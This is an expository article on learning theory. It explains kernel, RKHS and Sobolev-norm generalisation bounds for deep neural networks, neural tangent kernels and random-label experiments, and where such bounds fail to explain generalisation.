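# Generalisation bounds for deep neural networks from kernel and Sobolev-space norms, and what they fail to explain

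## What a generalisation bound says and how a kernel norm can supply one

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee on how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. The theory is old and works well for simple models such as linear classifiers. Deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of matrix multiplications and simple nonlinear functions, are a harder case. They often have far more adjustable parameters than training examples, enough to memorise the whole training set, yet they usually predict well on new data. Bounds based on the number of parameters cannot explain this.

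Theorists have therefore looked for other ways to measure how complicated a network is. One is to add up or multiply the sizes of its weights. Another is to treat the function the network computes as a vector in a space of functions and measure that vector's length. This idea comes from kernel methods, an older family of learning algorithms, for which it gives a simple bound. Theorists don't yet know how far it carries over to networks with many layers.

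Suppose the training set consists of $n$ independent examples $(x_i, y_i)$ drawn from a fixed distribution. A loss $\ell(f(x), y)$, assumed to lie between 0 and 1, measures how badly the prediction $f(x)$ misses the true value $y$. The training loss $\hat L(f)$ is the average loss over the $n$ examples, the expected loss $L(f)$ is the average over the whole distribution, and the generalisation gap is $L(f) - \hat L(f)$. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, a classifier that mislabels 2% of its training images and 7% of images across the distribution has a gap of 0.05.

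If $f$ is fixed before the data are collected, its training loss is an average of $n$ independent numbers between 0 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality keeps the gap below $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/2n}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, that is about 0.012. This argument fails for a trained $f$, because the algorithm picks $f$ for its low loss on the same examples used to measure its training loss.

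The standard fix is uniform convergence, which bounds the gap for every function in a class $F$ at once, so the bound covers whichever function training picks. For a finite class of $M$ functions, the term $\log(1/\delta)$ becomes $\log(M/\delta)$, so a million candidate functions raise the 0.012 only to about 0.029. But the functions that a neural network can compute form an infinite class, so we need a measure of size other than counting.

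### Rademacher complexity

The usual measure is how well the class can match noise. Attach to each training input a random sign $\varepsilon_i$, plus or minus one with equal probability. Find the function in $F$ that agrees best with those signs, and average the agreement over all choices of signs:

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(F) = \mathbb E_\varepsilon \, \sup_{f \in F} \, \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \varepsilon_i f(x_i).$$

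This is the (empirical) Rademacher complexity of $F$ on the sample. A class with a single function has complexity zero, since the signs average out. A class of $\pm 1$-valued classifiers that can reproduce every sign pattern on the sample has complexity 1, the maximum for such a class.

Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved general risk bounds from this quantity and applied them to decision trees, neural networks and support vector machines. The form now standard in textbooks is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $F$ satisfies

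$$L(f) \;\le\; \hat L(f) + 2\,\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\ell \circ F) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\ell \circ F$ is the class of losses that the functions in $F$ produce.

The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* gives the full proof, which uses an imaginary second sample. Swapping one training example for another changes the largest gap between expected and training loss over the class by at most $1/n$, so by McDiarmid's concentration inequality this gap is close to its average value with high probability. Replacing the expected loss with the average loss on a second sample of $n$ fresh examples can only increase that average, and turns the gap into the largest difference between two sample averages. Both samples come from the same distribution, so exchanging their $i$-th examples changes nothing on average, and a random exchange amounts to putting a random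 sign in front of the $i$-th difference. Separating the terms from the two samples then gives two copies of the Rademacher complexity, hence the factor 2. The factor 3 arises because McDiarmid's inequality is used again to replace the average complexity with the complexity on the sample at hand. The first use contributes one deviation term, and the second contributes two because the complexity appears twice in the bound.

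A cleverer proof could not give a much better bound that covers the whole class. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, state a converse, that the average size of the largest deviation is at least half the Rademacher complexity, less a term of order $1/\sqrt n$ (their version of the complexity takes absolute values, which matters little here). So if the complexity of a class does not shrink with more data, neither does the largest deviation. In the extreme case of classifiers that can reproduce every pattern of signs, the losses have complexity one half, the middle term of the inequality is 1, and the bound is vacuous because it exceeds the greatest possible loss.

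A loss is 1-Lipschitz if changing the prediction by some amount changes the loss by no more than that amount. The absolute error $|f(x)-y|$, cut off at 1, is an example. For such a loss, the contraction principle guarantees that the complexity of the losses is at most that of the functions themselves, so it is enough to bound $\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(F)$. *Learning Theory from First Principles* (Bach, 2025) gives a short proof by induction.

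### Kernels and the length of a function

A kernel is a symmetric function $k(x,y)$ of two inputs such that, for any finite set of inputs, the matrix with entries $k(x_i,x_j)$ has no negative eigenvalues. Aronszajn proved in 1950 that this condition holds exactly when $k$ can be written as an inner product $k(x,y) = \langle \varphi(x), \varphi(y)\rangle$, where the feature map $\varphi$ takes inputs to vectors in some possibly infinite-dimensional space.

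Every kernel comes with its own space of functions. Start with finite sums $f = \sum_i a_i k(\cdot, x_i)$, where $k(\cdot,x_i)$ is the function that sends $y$ to $k(y,x_i)$. Define the inner product of $k(\cdot,x)$ and $k(\cdot,y)$ to be $k(x,y)$, extend this to sums, and add the limits. The result is the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of $k$. Its defining feature is the reproducing property

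$$f(x) = \langle f, k(\cdot, x) \rangle,$$

so that evaluating a function at a point is the same as taking an inner product with a fixed vector. The RKHS norm $\|f\|$ is the length of $f$ in this space.

A simple example is the linear kernel on the plane, $k(x,y) = x_1y_1 + x_2y_2$. Its RKHS consists of the linear functions $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the norm of $f$ is the length of $w$. The function $f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2$ has norm 5, and its value at $x=(1,2)$ is 11, the inner product of $(3,4)$ with $(1,2)$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (an inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths) bounds this value by $5\sqrt5 \approx 11.2$, which is nearly tight. In any RKHS, the same inequality gives $|f(x)| \le \|f\|\sqrt{k(x,x)}$. It also shows that $|f(x)-f(y)|$ is at most $\|f\|$ times the distance between $k(\cdot,x)$ and $k(\cdot,y)$, so a function with a small norm cannot change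 much between inputs with similar features.

This is what makes the norm useful as a measure of complexity. Let $F_R$ be the ball of all functions with $\|f\| \le R$, and suppose that $k(x,x) \le B^2$ for every input. The reproducing property turns the sum in the Rademacher complexity into one inner product:

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(F_R) = \frac1n\, \mathbb E_\varepsilon \sup_{\|f\|\le R} \Big\langle f, \sum_{i=1}^n \varepsilon_i k(\cdot,x_i)\Big\rangle = \frac Rn \, \mathbb E_\varepsilon \Big\| \sum_{i=1}^n \varepsilon_i k(\cdot,x_i) \Big\|.$$

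The second equality holds because the best $f$ of length $R$ points in the same direction as the sum. What remains is the average length of a sum of $n$ vectors with random signs. The average of a length is at most the square root of the average squared length (Jensen's inequality), and the squared length expands into

$$\sum_{i,j} \mathbb E(\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j)\, k(x_i,x_j) = \sum_{i=1}^n k(x_i,x_i) \le nB^2.$$

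The cross terms vanish because two different signs are as likely to agree as to disagree. Putting the pieces together,

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(F_R) \le \frac Rn \cdot B\sqrt n = \frac{RB}{\sqrt n}.$$

The random signs make the $n$ vectors partly cancel, so their sum has length of order $\sqrt n$ rather than $n$. The argument does not involve the dimension or the number of parameters, as Bach points out for linear models in general, so the bound is just as good in an infinite-dimensional space.

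For example, suppose $R=10$, $B=1$, $n=10{,}000$, the loss is 1-Lipschitz and between 0 and 1, and the confidence level is 95%. The complexity is at most $10/100 = 0.1$, which contributes 0.2 to the bound. The confidence term is $3\sqrt{\log 40/20{,}000} \approx 0.04$, so the gap is at most about 0.24. (A variant of the inequality that uses the average complexity has a smaller confidence term and gives 0.21.) This guarantee is loose, since a model with zero training loss could still have an expected loss of 0.24. For the same $R$ and $B$, the bound is about $24/\sqrt n$, which is vacuous below about 580 examples. At 10,000 examples, it becomes vacuous once $R$ passes 48.

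The inequality for functions of norm at most $R$ requires choosing $R$ before seeing the data, but the norm is usually known only after training. To get around this, one can apply the bound to every whole-number radius at once and divide the 5% chance of failure among them, for instance by giving radius $r$ a fraction $1/(r(r+1))$ of that 5%. For a function whose norm turns out to be 10, the guarantee then weakens from 0.24 to about 0.26.

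Kernel methods use this trade-off directly. A support vector machine, for example, minimises the training loss plus a penalty that grows with the RKHS norm. Bartlett and colleagues explain that a learner that balances fit against a valid penalty does about as well as if it had known the best radius in advance. Neural network training includes no such penalty on the RKHS norm, so applying the bound to a network requires finding an RKHS that contains the network's function and showing that its norm there is not enormous.

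### Sobolev spaces and the condition on smoothness

The spaces that recent work uses for this are Sobolev spaces, which measure a function by the size of its derivatives. The convenient definition goes through the Fourier transform $\hat f(\omega)$, which describes how much of each frequency $\omega$ the function contains. Taking a derivative multiplies $\hat f(\omega)$ by a factor proportional to the frequency, so a penalty on high frequencies is a penalty on derivatives. On $\mathbb R^d$ the Sobolev norm of order $s$ is

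$$\|f\|_s^2 = \frac1{(2\pi)^d}\int_{\mathbb R^d} |\hat f(\omega)|^2\,(1+|\omega|^2)^s \, d\omega,$$

and the Sobolev space of order $s$ contains the functions for which this is finite (authors differ on the factors of $2\pi$). In one dimension with $s=1$ the squared norm is just $\int f^2 + \int (f')^2$. The space is then an RKHS with kernel $k(x,y) = \tfrac12 e^{-|x-y|}$, so that $B^2 = \tfrac12$, and the ball bound applies as it stands.

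It does not apply for every order. Write $f(x)$ as the inverse Fourier transform of $\hat f$, multiply and divide by the weight $(1+|\omega|^2)^{s/2}$, and use Cauchy–Schwarz:

$$|f(x)| \le \frac1{(2\pi)^d}\int |\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega \le \|f\|_s \left( \frac1{(2\pi)^d}\int \frac{d\omega}{(1+|\omega|^2)^s} \right)^{1/2}.$$

The integral on the right is the value $k(x,x)$ of the kernel. In $d$ dimensions, the frequencies at distance about $r$ from the origin fill a shell whose volume grows like $r^{d-1}$, while the integrand falls like $r^{-2s}$, so the integral is finite only if $s > d/2$.

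When $s$ is below $d/2$, the failure is complete. Take a smooth bump of height 1 and squeeze it to width $h$. Its squared derivatives of order $m$ grow like $h^{-2m}$, but they are nonzero only on a region of volume proportional to $h^d$, so their integral scales like $h^{d-2m}$. If every order that the norm counts is below $d/2$, all these integrals go to zero as the bump narrows. A spike of height 1 at a training point can then have a norm close to zero, so a function of tiny norm can match any labels, and the Rademacher complexity of even a small ball is infinite. When $s$ is above $d/2$, the norm of the spike grows without bound as it narrows. At exactly $d/2$, the Fourier integral that would give the kernel's value at zero distance still diverges, but only logarithmically. The case $s=0$ is the space $L^2$ of square-integrable functions, which Bach uses as his example of a Hilbert space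 too large to be an RKHS. Evaluation at a point would need a function with all of its mass at that point, and $L^2$ contains no such function.

The condition is strict in high dimensions. A 28-by-28 greyscale image has 784 coordinates, so functions in a Sobolev RKHS on such images must have square-integrable derivatives up to an order $s > 392$. The excess smoothness, $\alpha = s - d/2$, controls how strongly the size of the weights affects the Sobolev bounds for networks. *Koopman-based generalization bound* (Hashimoto, Sonoda and colleagues, 2023) places a Sobolev space on each layer of a network and tracks the norm from layer to layer using Koopman operators, the linear operators that compose a function with a fixed map.

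### Bounds that multiply the norms of the layers

Most earlier norm-based bounds for networks used the weight matrices directly. Suppose a network has $L$ layers with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$, and its inputs have length at most $B$. The spectral norm $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector, and the Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The 100-by-100 identity matrix has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm 10, so the choice of norm can matter. With a single layer and a single output, both norms equal the length of the weight vector $w$, and the linear-kernel case of the ball bound gives complexity at most $\|w\|B/\sqrt n$. Theorists then had to work out what replaces $\|w\|$ when there are many layers.

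Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, gave an answer for networks with the ReLU activation, $\max(0,z)$. Up to a constant, the complexity is at most

$$\frac{B\, 2^{L-1} \prod_{j=1}^L \|W_j\|_F}{\sqrt n}.$$

The proof peels off one layer at a time. Each layer contributes its Frobenius norm as a factor, and each application of the activation function contributes a factor of 2. The resulting bound does not depend explicitly on the width of the layers, but it contains a factor that grows exponentially with depth.

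Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, replaced most of the Frobenius norms by spectral ones. Their bound is for classifiers and involves the margin, the amount by which the score of the correct class exceeds the highest other score. The error on new data is at most the fraction of training examples with margin below $\gamma$, plus a confidence term, plus a term that, up to logarithmic factors, is

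$$\frac{B}{\gamma\sqrt n} \prod_{j=1}^L \|W_j\| \left( \sum_{j=1}^L \Big( \frac{\|W_j^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|W_j\|} \Big)^{2/3} \right)^{3/2},$$

where $\|W^\top\|_{2,1}$ is the sum of the lengths of the rows of $W$. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky also looked at what the formula does in practice. They trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, once with the true labels and once with random ones. Without normalisation, the two sets of margins looked much alike. Divided by the complexity in the bound, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. So the formula can pick out the harder problem, whatever its numerical size.

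Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, returned to Frobenius norms and removed the exponential factor:

$$\frac{B\left(\sqrt{2\log 2 \cdot L}+1\right)\prod_{j=1}^L \|W_j\|_F}{\sqrt n}.$$

They peel the layers inside an exponential function and take a logarithm at the end. The logarithm turns the accumulated factor $2^L$ into $L \log 2$, and a suitable choice of scale turns this into $\sqrt L$. For ten layers of Frobenius norm 1, this reduces a factor of $2^9 = 512$ to about 4.7. For networks whose products of norms stay below a constant, they also found bounds that don't depend explicitly on depth but fall more slowly with $n$.

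That last condition is hard to meet. If every layer has Frobenius norm 2, twenty layers multiply the bound by about a million, and Golowich and colleagues call the assumption "quite restrictive in practice". They also proved that a product of norms across the layers is in general unavoidable for classes of this kind, and that controlling spectral norms alone cannot make a bound independent of network size. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) comes close to that limit with a size-independent bound for deep networks that needs the Frobenius norm of only the first layer and spectral norms for the rest. The bound still contains a product of norms, and the underlying analysis requires a number of examples that grows exponentially in the square of the norm divided by the desired accuracy.

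### Five tests for an explanation

A valid bound may still explain nothing about why a network generalises. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, set out five criteria for a bound that does.

1. The bound should be small, and at the very least below the greatest possible loss.
2. It should depend on the width and depth of the network as the actual gap does. In practice wider networks often generalise better, so the bound should not grow with width.
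3. It should apply to the network that training actually produces, without compression, added noise or extra regularisation.
4. It should rise as a larger share of the training labels becomes random.
5. It should fall as the training set grows, at the same rate as the actual gap.

No criterion is hard to meet on its own. A classical bound that counts parameters, of order depth times width over $\sqrt n$, applies to the trained network and falls with more data, but it is the same for true and random labels and is vacuous for large networks. The bounds of Neyshabur and colleagues and their successors also apply to the trained network, and they change when the labels are random because the norms change, but they grow exponentially with depth and are far too large for realistic networks. By 2019 some bounds had reached values below 1 on handwritten digits and even on ImageNet, a large collection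 of photographs, but only for networks modified by adding random noise to the weights and, for ImageNet, by compression as well. Nagarajan and Kolter knew of no bound that met even the first four criteria together.

Nagarajan and Kolter added the fifth criterion after measuring weight norms in trained networks that grow with the training set. Every formula above has $\sqrt n$ in the denominator, but the numerator can grow too. The ball bound $RB/\sqrt n$ falls as $1/\sqrt n$ only if the same radius $R$ still contains the trained function when there is more data. If fitting four times as many examples doubles the norm, the bound does not fall at all.

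## A wide network trained on true and on random labels

An experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, helps explain why Nagarajan and Kolter require a bound to rise with the share of random labels. Zhang and colleagues replaced the label of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs with one of the ten classes chosen at random, then trained standard networks on the result. They kept the architectures, the optimiser (stochastic gradient descent) and its settings the same as for the true labels. The accuracies below, in percent, are for training without data augmentation or any penalty on the weights.

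| Network | Parameters | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

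All four networks also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. Guessing gives 10% accuracy on the test set, so the networks memorised the random labels without learning anything that helped on the test set. Inception's generalisation gap was about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones.

A larger Inception network also fitted 95.2% of random labels on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, networks fitted the training set even with random noise in place of the image pixels. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. Fitting random labels took longer, but only by a small constant factor.

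### Why the architecture alone cannot give a useful bound

A bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples must hold for every data distribution, including photographs with independent random labels, where Inception's generalisation gap is 0.90. However it is proved, such a bound must therefore be about 0.90 or more for Inception even on the true labels, where the actual gap is 0.14. Bounds based on Rademacher complexity have the same problem, since a class that can fit random signs has complexity near 1. Zhang and colleagues point out that uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change what an algorithm learns, fails as well, because it is a property of the algorithm and does not depend on the labels.

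Even with explicit regularisation by weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the weights), Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted the random CIFAR-10 labels, though AlexNet did not. Memorising labels does not take an unusually large network either. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n+d$ weights can produce any labels on $n$ distinct inputs of dimension $d$. For their version of CIFAR-10 that is about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that deep networks have no simple model class, even in the effective sense, but still generalise on natural data.

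Whatever controls the gap must therefore involve the data. In *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) ask which property of the dataset controls the gap when everything else is fixed. They note that decision trees also memorise random data and generalise on real data, and nobody finds this mysterious. A tree that fits random labels is simply bigger than one that fits true labels. For a kernel method, the natural counterpart of tree size is the RKHS norm.

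### The kernel of a very wide network

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, turned this into a bound for one kind of network. It has a single hidden layer of $m$ ReLU neurons,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r \max(0,\, w_r\cdot x),$$

and its inputs have length 1. The output weights $a_r$ are random signs that never change. Gradient descent on the squared error trains only the vectors $w_r$, which start out small and random.

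If the weights move very little during training, the output is almost a linear function of the movement. Training then amounts to linear regression in which the features of an input $x$ are the derivatives of $f(x)$ with respect to the weights at initialisation. For neuron $r$ that derivative is $a_r x/\sqrt m$ if the neuron is active ($w_r \cdot x > 0$) and zero otherwise. The inner product of the features of $x_i$ and $x_j$ is therefore $x_i\cdot x_j$ times the share of neurons that are active on both. A random direction $w$ has a positive inner product with both inputs if it falls in a wedge of angle $\pi-\theta$ out of the full $2\pi$, where $\theta = \arccos(x_i \cdot x_j)$ is the angle between them. For a very wide network the inner products settle down to

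$$H_{ij} = \frac{x_i\cdot x_j\,\big(\pi-\arccos(x_i\cdot x_j)\big)}{2\pi}.$$

This is a neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. It depends on the architecture and the distribution of the initial weights but not on the labels. The labels affect which function training selects.

Among all functions in the RKHS that fit the labels $y$ exactly, the one with the smallest norm has the form $f=\sum_i c_i k(\cdot,x_i)$. Any other function that fits the labels differs from $f$ by some $g$ that is zero at every training input. By the reproducing property $g$ is orthogonal to each $k(\cdot,x_i)$ and so to $f$, which means that adding it can only increase the length. Fitting the labels requires $Hc=y$, so $c=H^{-1}y$ and

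$$\|f\|^2 = c^\top H c = y^\top H^{-1} y.$$

For the ball bound of the previous section we also need $B^2$, the value of the kernel at identical inputs, which is $\tfrac12$. Twice the complexity $RB/\sqrt n$ is then

$$2\cdot\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1}y}{n}},$$

which is exactly the main term in the bound of Arora and colleagues. They reach it through the weights. They show that gradient descent moves the weight matrix a total distance of about $\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y}$, and then bound the Rademacher complexity of all networks within that distance of the starting point. Since the trained network has essentially zero training loss, the result bounds the expected loss itself, for any 1-Lipschitz loss between 0 and 1. The remaining term is of order $\sqrt{\log(n/\lambda_0\delta)/n}$, where $\lambda_0$ is a lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue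 of $H$. The width $m$ does not appear in the bound, and anyone can compute the main term from the training data before training anything.

### What labels cost

For two unit inputs with inner product 0.9, an angle of about 26 degrees, the diagonal entries of $H$ are 0.5 and the off-diagonal entry is $0.9\times(\pi-0.451)/2\pi \approx 0.385$. The eigenvalues are 0.885, for the direction in which the two labels agree, and 0.115, for the direction in which they differ. Equal labels $(1,1)$ give $y^\top H^{-1}y = 2/0.885 \approx 2.3$. Opposite labels $(1,-1)$ give a larger value, $2/0.115\approx 17.5$, because the function has to change quickly between two similar inputs.

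Random labels often ask for such changes. If every $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, then $y^\top y=n$ and the average of $y^\top H y$ is the sum of the diagonal entries, $n/2$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality followed by Jensen's gives

$$n^2=(y^\top y)^2\le (y^\top Hy)(y^\top H^{-1}y) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb E\big[y^\top H^{-1}y\big]\ \ge\ \frac{n^2}{\mathbb E[y^\top Hy]} = 2n.$$

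Putting $2n$ into the bound gives $\sqrt{2\cdot 2n/n}=2$, twice the greatest possible loss. (The same two inequalities show that the average of the square root is also at least 2.) The value is exactly 2 when all inputs are orthogonal, and larger when some are similar. More data does not bring it below 2. A vacuous bound is correct here in the sense that the training data contain no information about new labels, although random guessing is wrong only half the time.

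When the labels instead follow a simple rule, $y_i=\beta\cdot x_i$ with $\beta$ of length 1, Arora and colleagues prove that $\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y}$ is at most 3 however many examples there are. With 10,000 examples the main term is then at most about 0.042, and this limit falls as $1/\sqrt n$. They prove similar limits for even powers of $\beta\cdot x$ and for sums of such functions, but not for odd powers above the first. The power series of this kernel contains only the first power and even powers of $x_i\cdot x_j$, so its RKHS does not contain a cubic rule. Giving each neuron a bias, a trainable constant added to its input, removes the restriction.

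To test the bound on images, Arora and colleagues used two classes each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, with 10,000 training images, 2,000 test images and a hidden layer of 10,000 neurons. They randomised a growing share of the labels, trained to convergence each time and compared $\sqrt{2y^\top H^{-1}y/n}$ with the measured test error. Both rose as more labels were randomised, and the complexity measure almost matched the trend in the error. A norm computed from the data can therefore distinguish true labels from random ones, unlike any measure that depends only on the architecture.

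The same matrix also determines how fast the network trains. After $t$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the part of the error along an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is about $(1-\eta\lambda)^t$ times its initial size. In the example with two inputs, the network learns the shared part of the labels nearly eight times as fast as the difference between them. On the images, the true labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Random labels were spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors, and gradient descent took longer to fit them. It took longer still to fit labels that the experimenters placed along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.

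### Where the argument stops applying

The theorems assume networks far wider than any in use. The result on training speed requires a width that grows as $n^7/\lambda_0^4$, divided further by other small quantities. With 10,000 examples, $n^7$ is $10^{28}$, while the networks in the experiment had $10^4$ neurons. The close match on MNIST and CIFAR-10 is therefore evidence that the formula works beyond the range of its proof, but only for two-class problems, with one trained layer and a small initialisation.

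The total distance the weights move stays near $\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y}$ as the network widens, so the distance each of the $m$ neurons moves shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt m$. Almost every neuron therefore stays active on the same inputs throughout training, and the network keeps the features of its random initialisation instead of learning new ones. Feature learning is how trained networks solve some tasks that fixed kernels cannot.

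Even among fixed kernels, a smaller norm need not mean a smaller error. Zhang and colleagues computed the minimum-norm function that fits the MNIST labels exactly. With a kernel on the unprocessed images, the norm was about 220 and the test error 1.2%. After a wavelet transform of the images, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. The ball bound still holds, because it is only an upper limit and depends on $RB$, not on $R$ alone. But norms from different kernels are not directly comparable, so the norm is more useful for comparing two sets of labels than for choosing between two models.

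### Deep tangent kernels have the same space as shallow ones

The tangent kernel also exists for networks with many layers, all of them trained. For fully connected ReLU networks, its RKHS norm is at most a constant factor smaller than that of a shallow network's tangent kernel, even for functions that deep networks represent well.

On the unit sphere in $\mathbb R^d$, all kernels that depend only on $u=x\cdot y$ have the same eigenfunctions, the spherical harmonics, which are the analogue of sines and cosines on a circle. These kernels differ only in the eigenvalue $\mu_k$ for each frequency $k$. A function whose harmonics have coefficients $a_{k,j}$ has squared RKHS norm $\sum a_{k,j}^2/\mu_k$, so how fast $\mu_k$ falls determines which functions are in the RKHS and how much their high frequencies add to the norm.

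Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, showed that this rate depends on how the kernel behaves when the two inputs nearly coincide. If the first non-integer power of $t$ in its expansion at $u=1-t$ is $t^\nu$, then $\mu_k$ falls as $k^{-d-2\nu+1}$ (apart from some parity exceptions). Two functions generate the ReLU tangent kernels of every depth:

$$\kappa_0(1-t) = 1-\frac{\sqrt2}{\pi}\sqrt t+\dots,\qquad \kappa_1(1-t)=1-t+\frac{2\sqrt2}{3\pi}t^{3/2}+\dots$$

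The lowest non-integer power in the expansion of the two-layer kernel $u\kappa_0(u)+\kappa_1(u)$ near $t=0$ is $\sqrt t$. Each further layer multiplies the kernel by $\kappa_0(\kappa_1(\cdots))$ and adds another composition of $\kappa_1$. Near $t=0$ the inner function is $1-t$ to leading order, so applying $\kappa_0$ to it again gives an expansion that begins $1-(\sqrt2/\pi)\sqrt t$. The $\sqrt t$ term therefore remains after every layer and no layer adds a lower non-integer power, so $\mu_k$ falls as $k^{-d}$ at every depth.

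The Laplace kernel $e^{-c\|x-y\|}$, a standard kernel not derived from networks, has the same $\sqrt{t}$ term, because points on the unit sphere are $\sqrt{2t}$ apart, where $t = 1 - x \cdot y$. Geifman, Yadav and colleagues proved in *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) that the Laplace kernel's RKHS on the sphere equals that of the two-layer tangent kernel with bias and lies inside those of the deeper ones. They conjectured that the spaces are equal at every depth. Chen and Xu proved this in *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS* (2020) by comparing the kernels' power series, and Bietti and Bach reached the same conclusion from the eigenvalues at about the same time.

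Kernels of different depths can share a function space but have different norms, so depth can still change the bound. In Chen and Xu's expansion, the coefficient of the square root grows in the ratio 1 : 3 : 6 : 10 for networks of two to five layers, while the kernel's value at identical inputs, $B^2$, grows as 2 : 3 : 4 : 5. For a function made of high frequencies, $R^2$ is inversely proportional to the coefficient. Going from two layers to five therefore divides $R^2B^2$ by four and the bound by two. This reduction is the same for every such function, whether or not it has the layered structure that suits a deep network. On the circle, *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) gives the eigenvalues at depth $D$ as about $D^2/k^2$, so depth again changes them only by a factor that does not depend on $k$.

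Depth also made little difference in experiments. Bietti and Bach fitted tangent kernels of two to five layers to 50,000 images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. As depth increased, test accuracy on MNIST was 98.49%, 98.53%, 98.49% and 98.46%, and on Fashion-MNIST it fell from 90.65% to 90.50%. The Laplace kernel got 98.39% and 90.38%. The conclusion applies to fully connected ReLU networks. Bietti and Bach leave open whether depth helps convolutional kernels, and with a step function in place of the ReLU, the kernel's function space does grow with depth when only the last layer is trained. But gradient descent cannot train the inner layers of a step network, because their gradients are zero. Bartlett and colleagues survey results of this kind and remark that none of them supports a benefit of depth in optimisation or generalisation.

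### The tangent kernel as a Sobolev space

An eigenvalue decay of $k^{-d}$ on the sphere gives a Sobolev space of order $d/2$. The sphere has dimension $d-1$, so this is half a derivative above the minimum of $(d-1)/2$. Two papers extend the result from the sphere to regions of $\mathbb R^d$. El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks*, prove that on any bounded region with a reasonably regular boundary, such as a ball or a cube, the RKHS of the two-layer ReLU tangent kernel with biases is the Sobolev space of order $(d+1)/2$. Their proof appends a 1 to each input and rescales the result to length 1, which maps the region to the upper half of the unit sphere in $\mathbb R^{d+1}$. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) obtains the same order on regions with smooth boundaries by showing that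 the tangent kernel is equivalent to $e^{-\|x-y\|}$ on them.

The excess smoothness is therefore $\alpha=\tfrac12$ in every dimension. For 28-by-28 images the order is 392.5, just over the minimum of 392. Squeezing a bump of height 1 to width $h$ multiplies its squared norm by about $h^{d-2s}=1/h$, so the squared norm needed to fit one label that differs from its neighbours' labels is inversely proportional to the distance between the inputs when they are close. The formula for two inputs behaves in the same way. Raising their inner product from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the distance between them from 0.45 to 0.14 and raises the squared norm needed to fit opposite labels from 17.5 to about 73.

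Smoothness of this kind is a poor predictor of generalisation in high dimensions. El Khoury and colleagues show that wide networks, stopped early, learn a function of Sobolev order $r$ (up to the order of the RKHS) with a squared error that falls as $n^{-2r/(2r+d)}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and that no method can achieve a faster rate over all such functions. For $r=1$ and $d=784$ the exponent is $2/786$, so halving the error takes $2^{393}$ times as many examples. Networks learn to classify digits from a few thousand images, so the labels of real images must have much more structure than one square-integrable derivative. Either they are extremely smooth in the Sobolev sense, or they have regularities that a Sobolev norm on the pixels does not measure.

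## The Sobolev-space bound for networks with injective weight matrices

The tangent kernel describes a network whose weights barely move during training, and the networks people use do not always behave this way. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019), in *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, compared tangent kernels before and after training on CIFAR-10 at many widths. For a wide, plain convolutional network, the kernel hardly changed apart from an overall rescaling. For Wide ResNets, whose skip connections add a layer's input to its output, the trained kernel resembled the initial one less as the width grew, the opposite of what the theory predicts. A bound for such networks has to be based on the trained weights.

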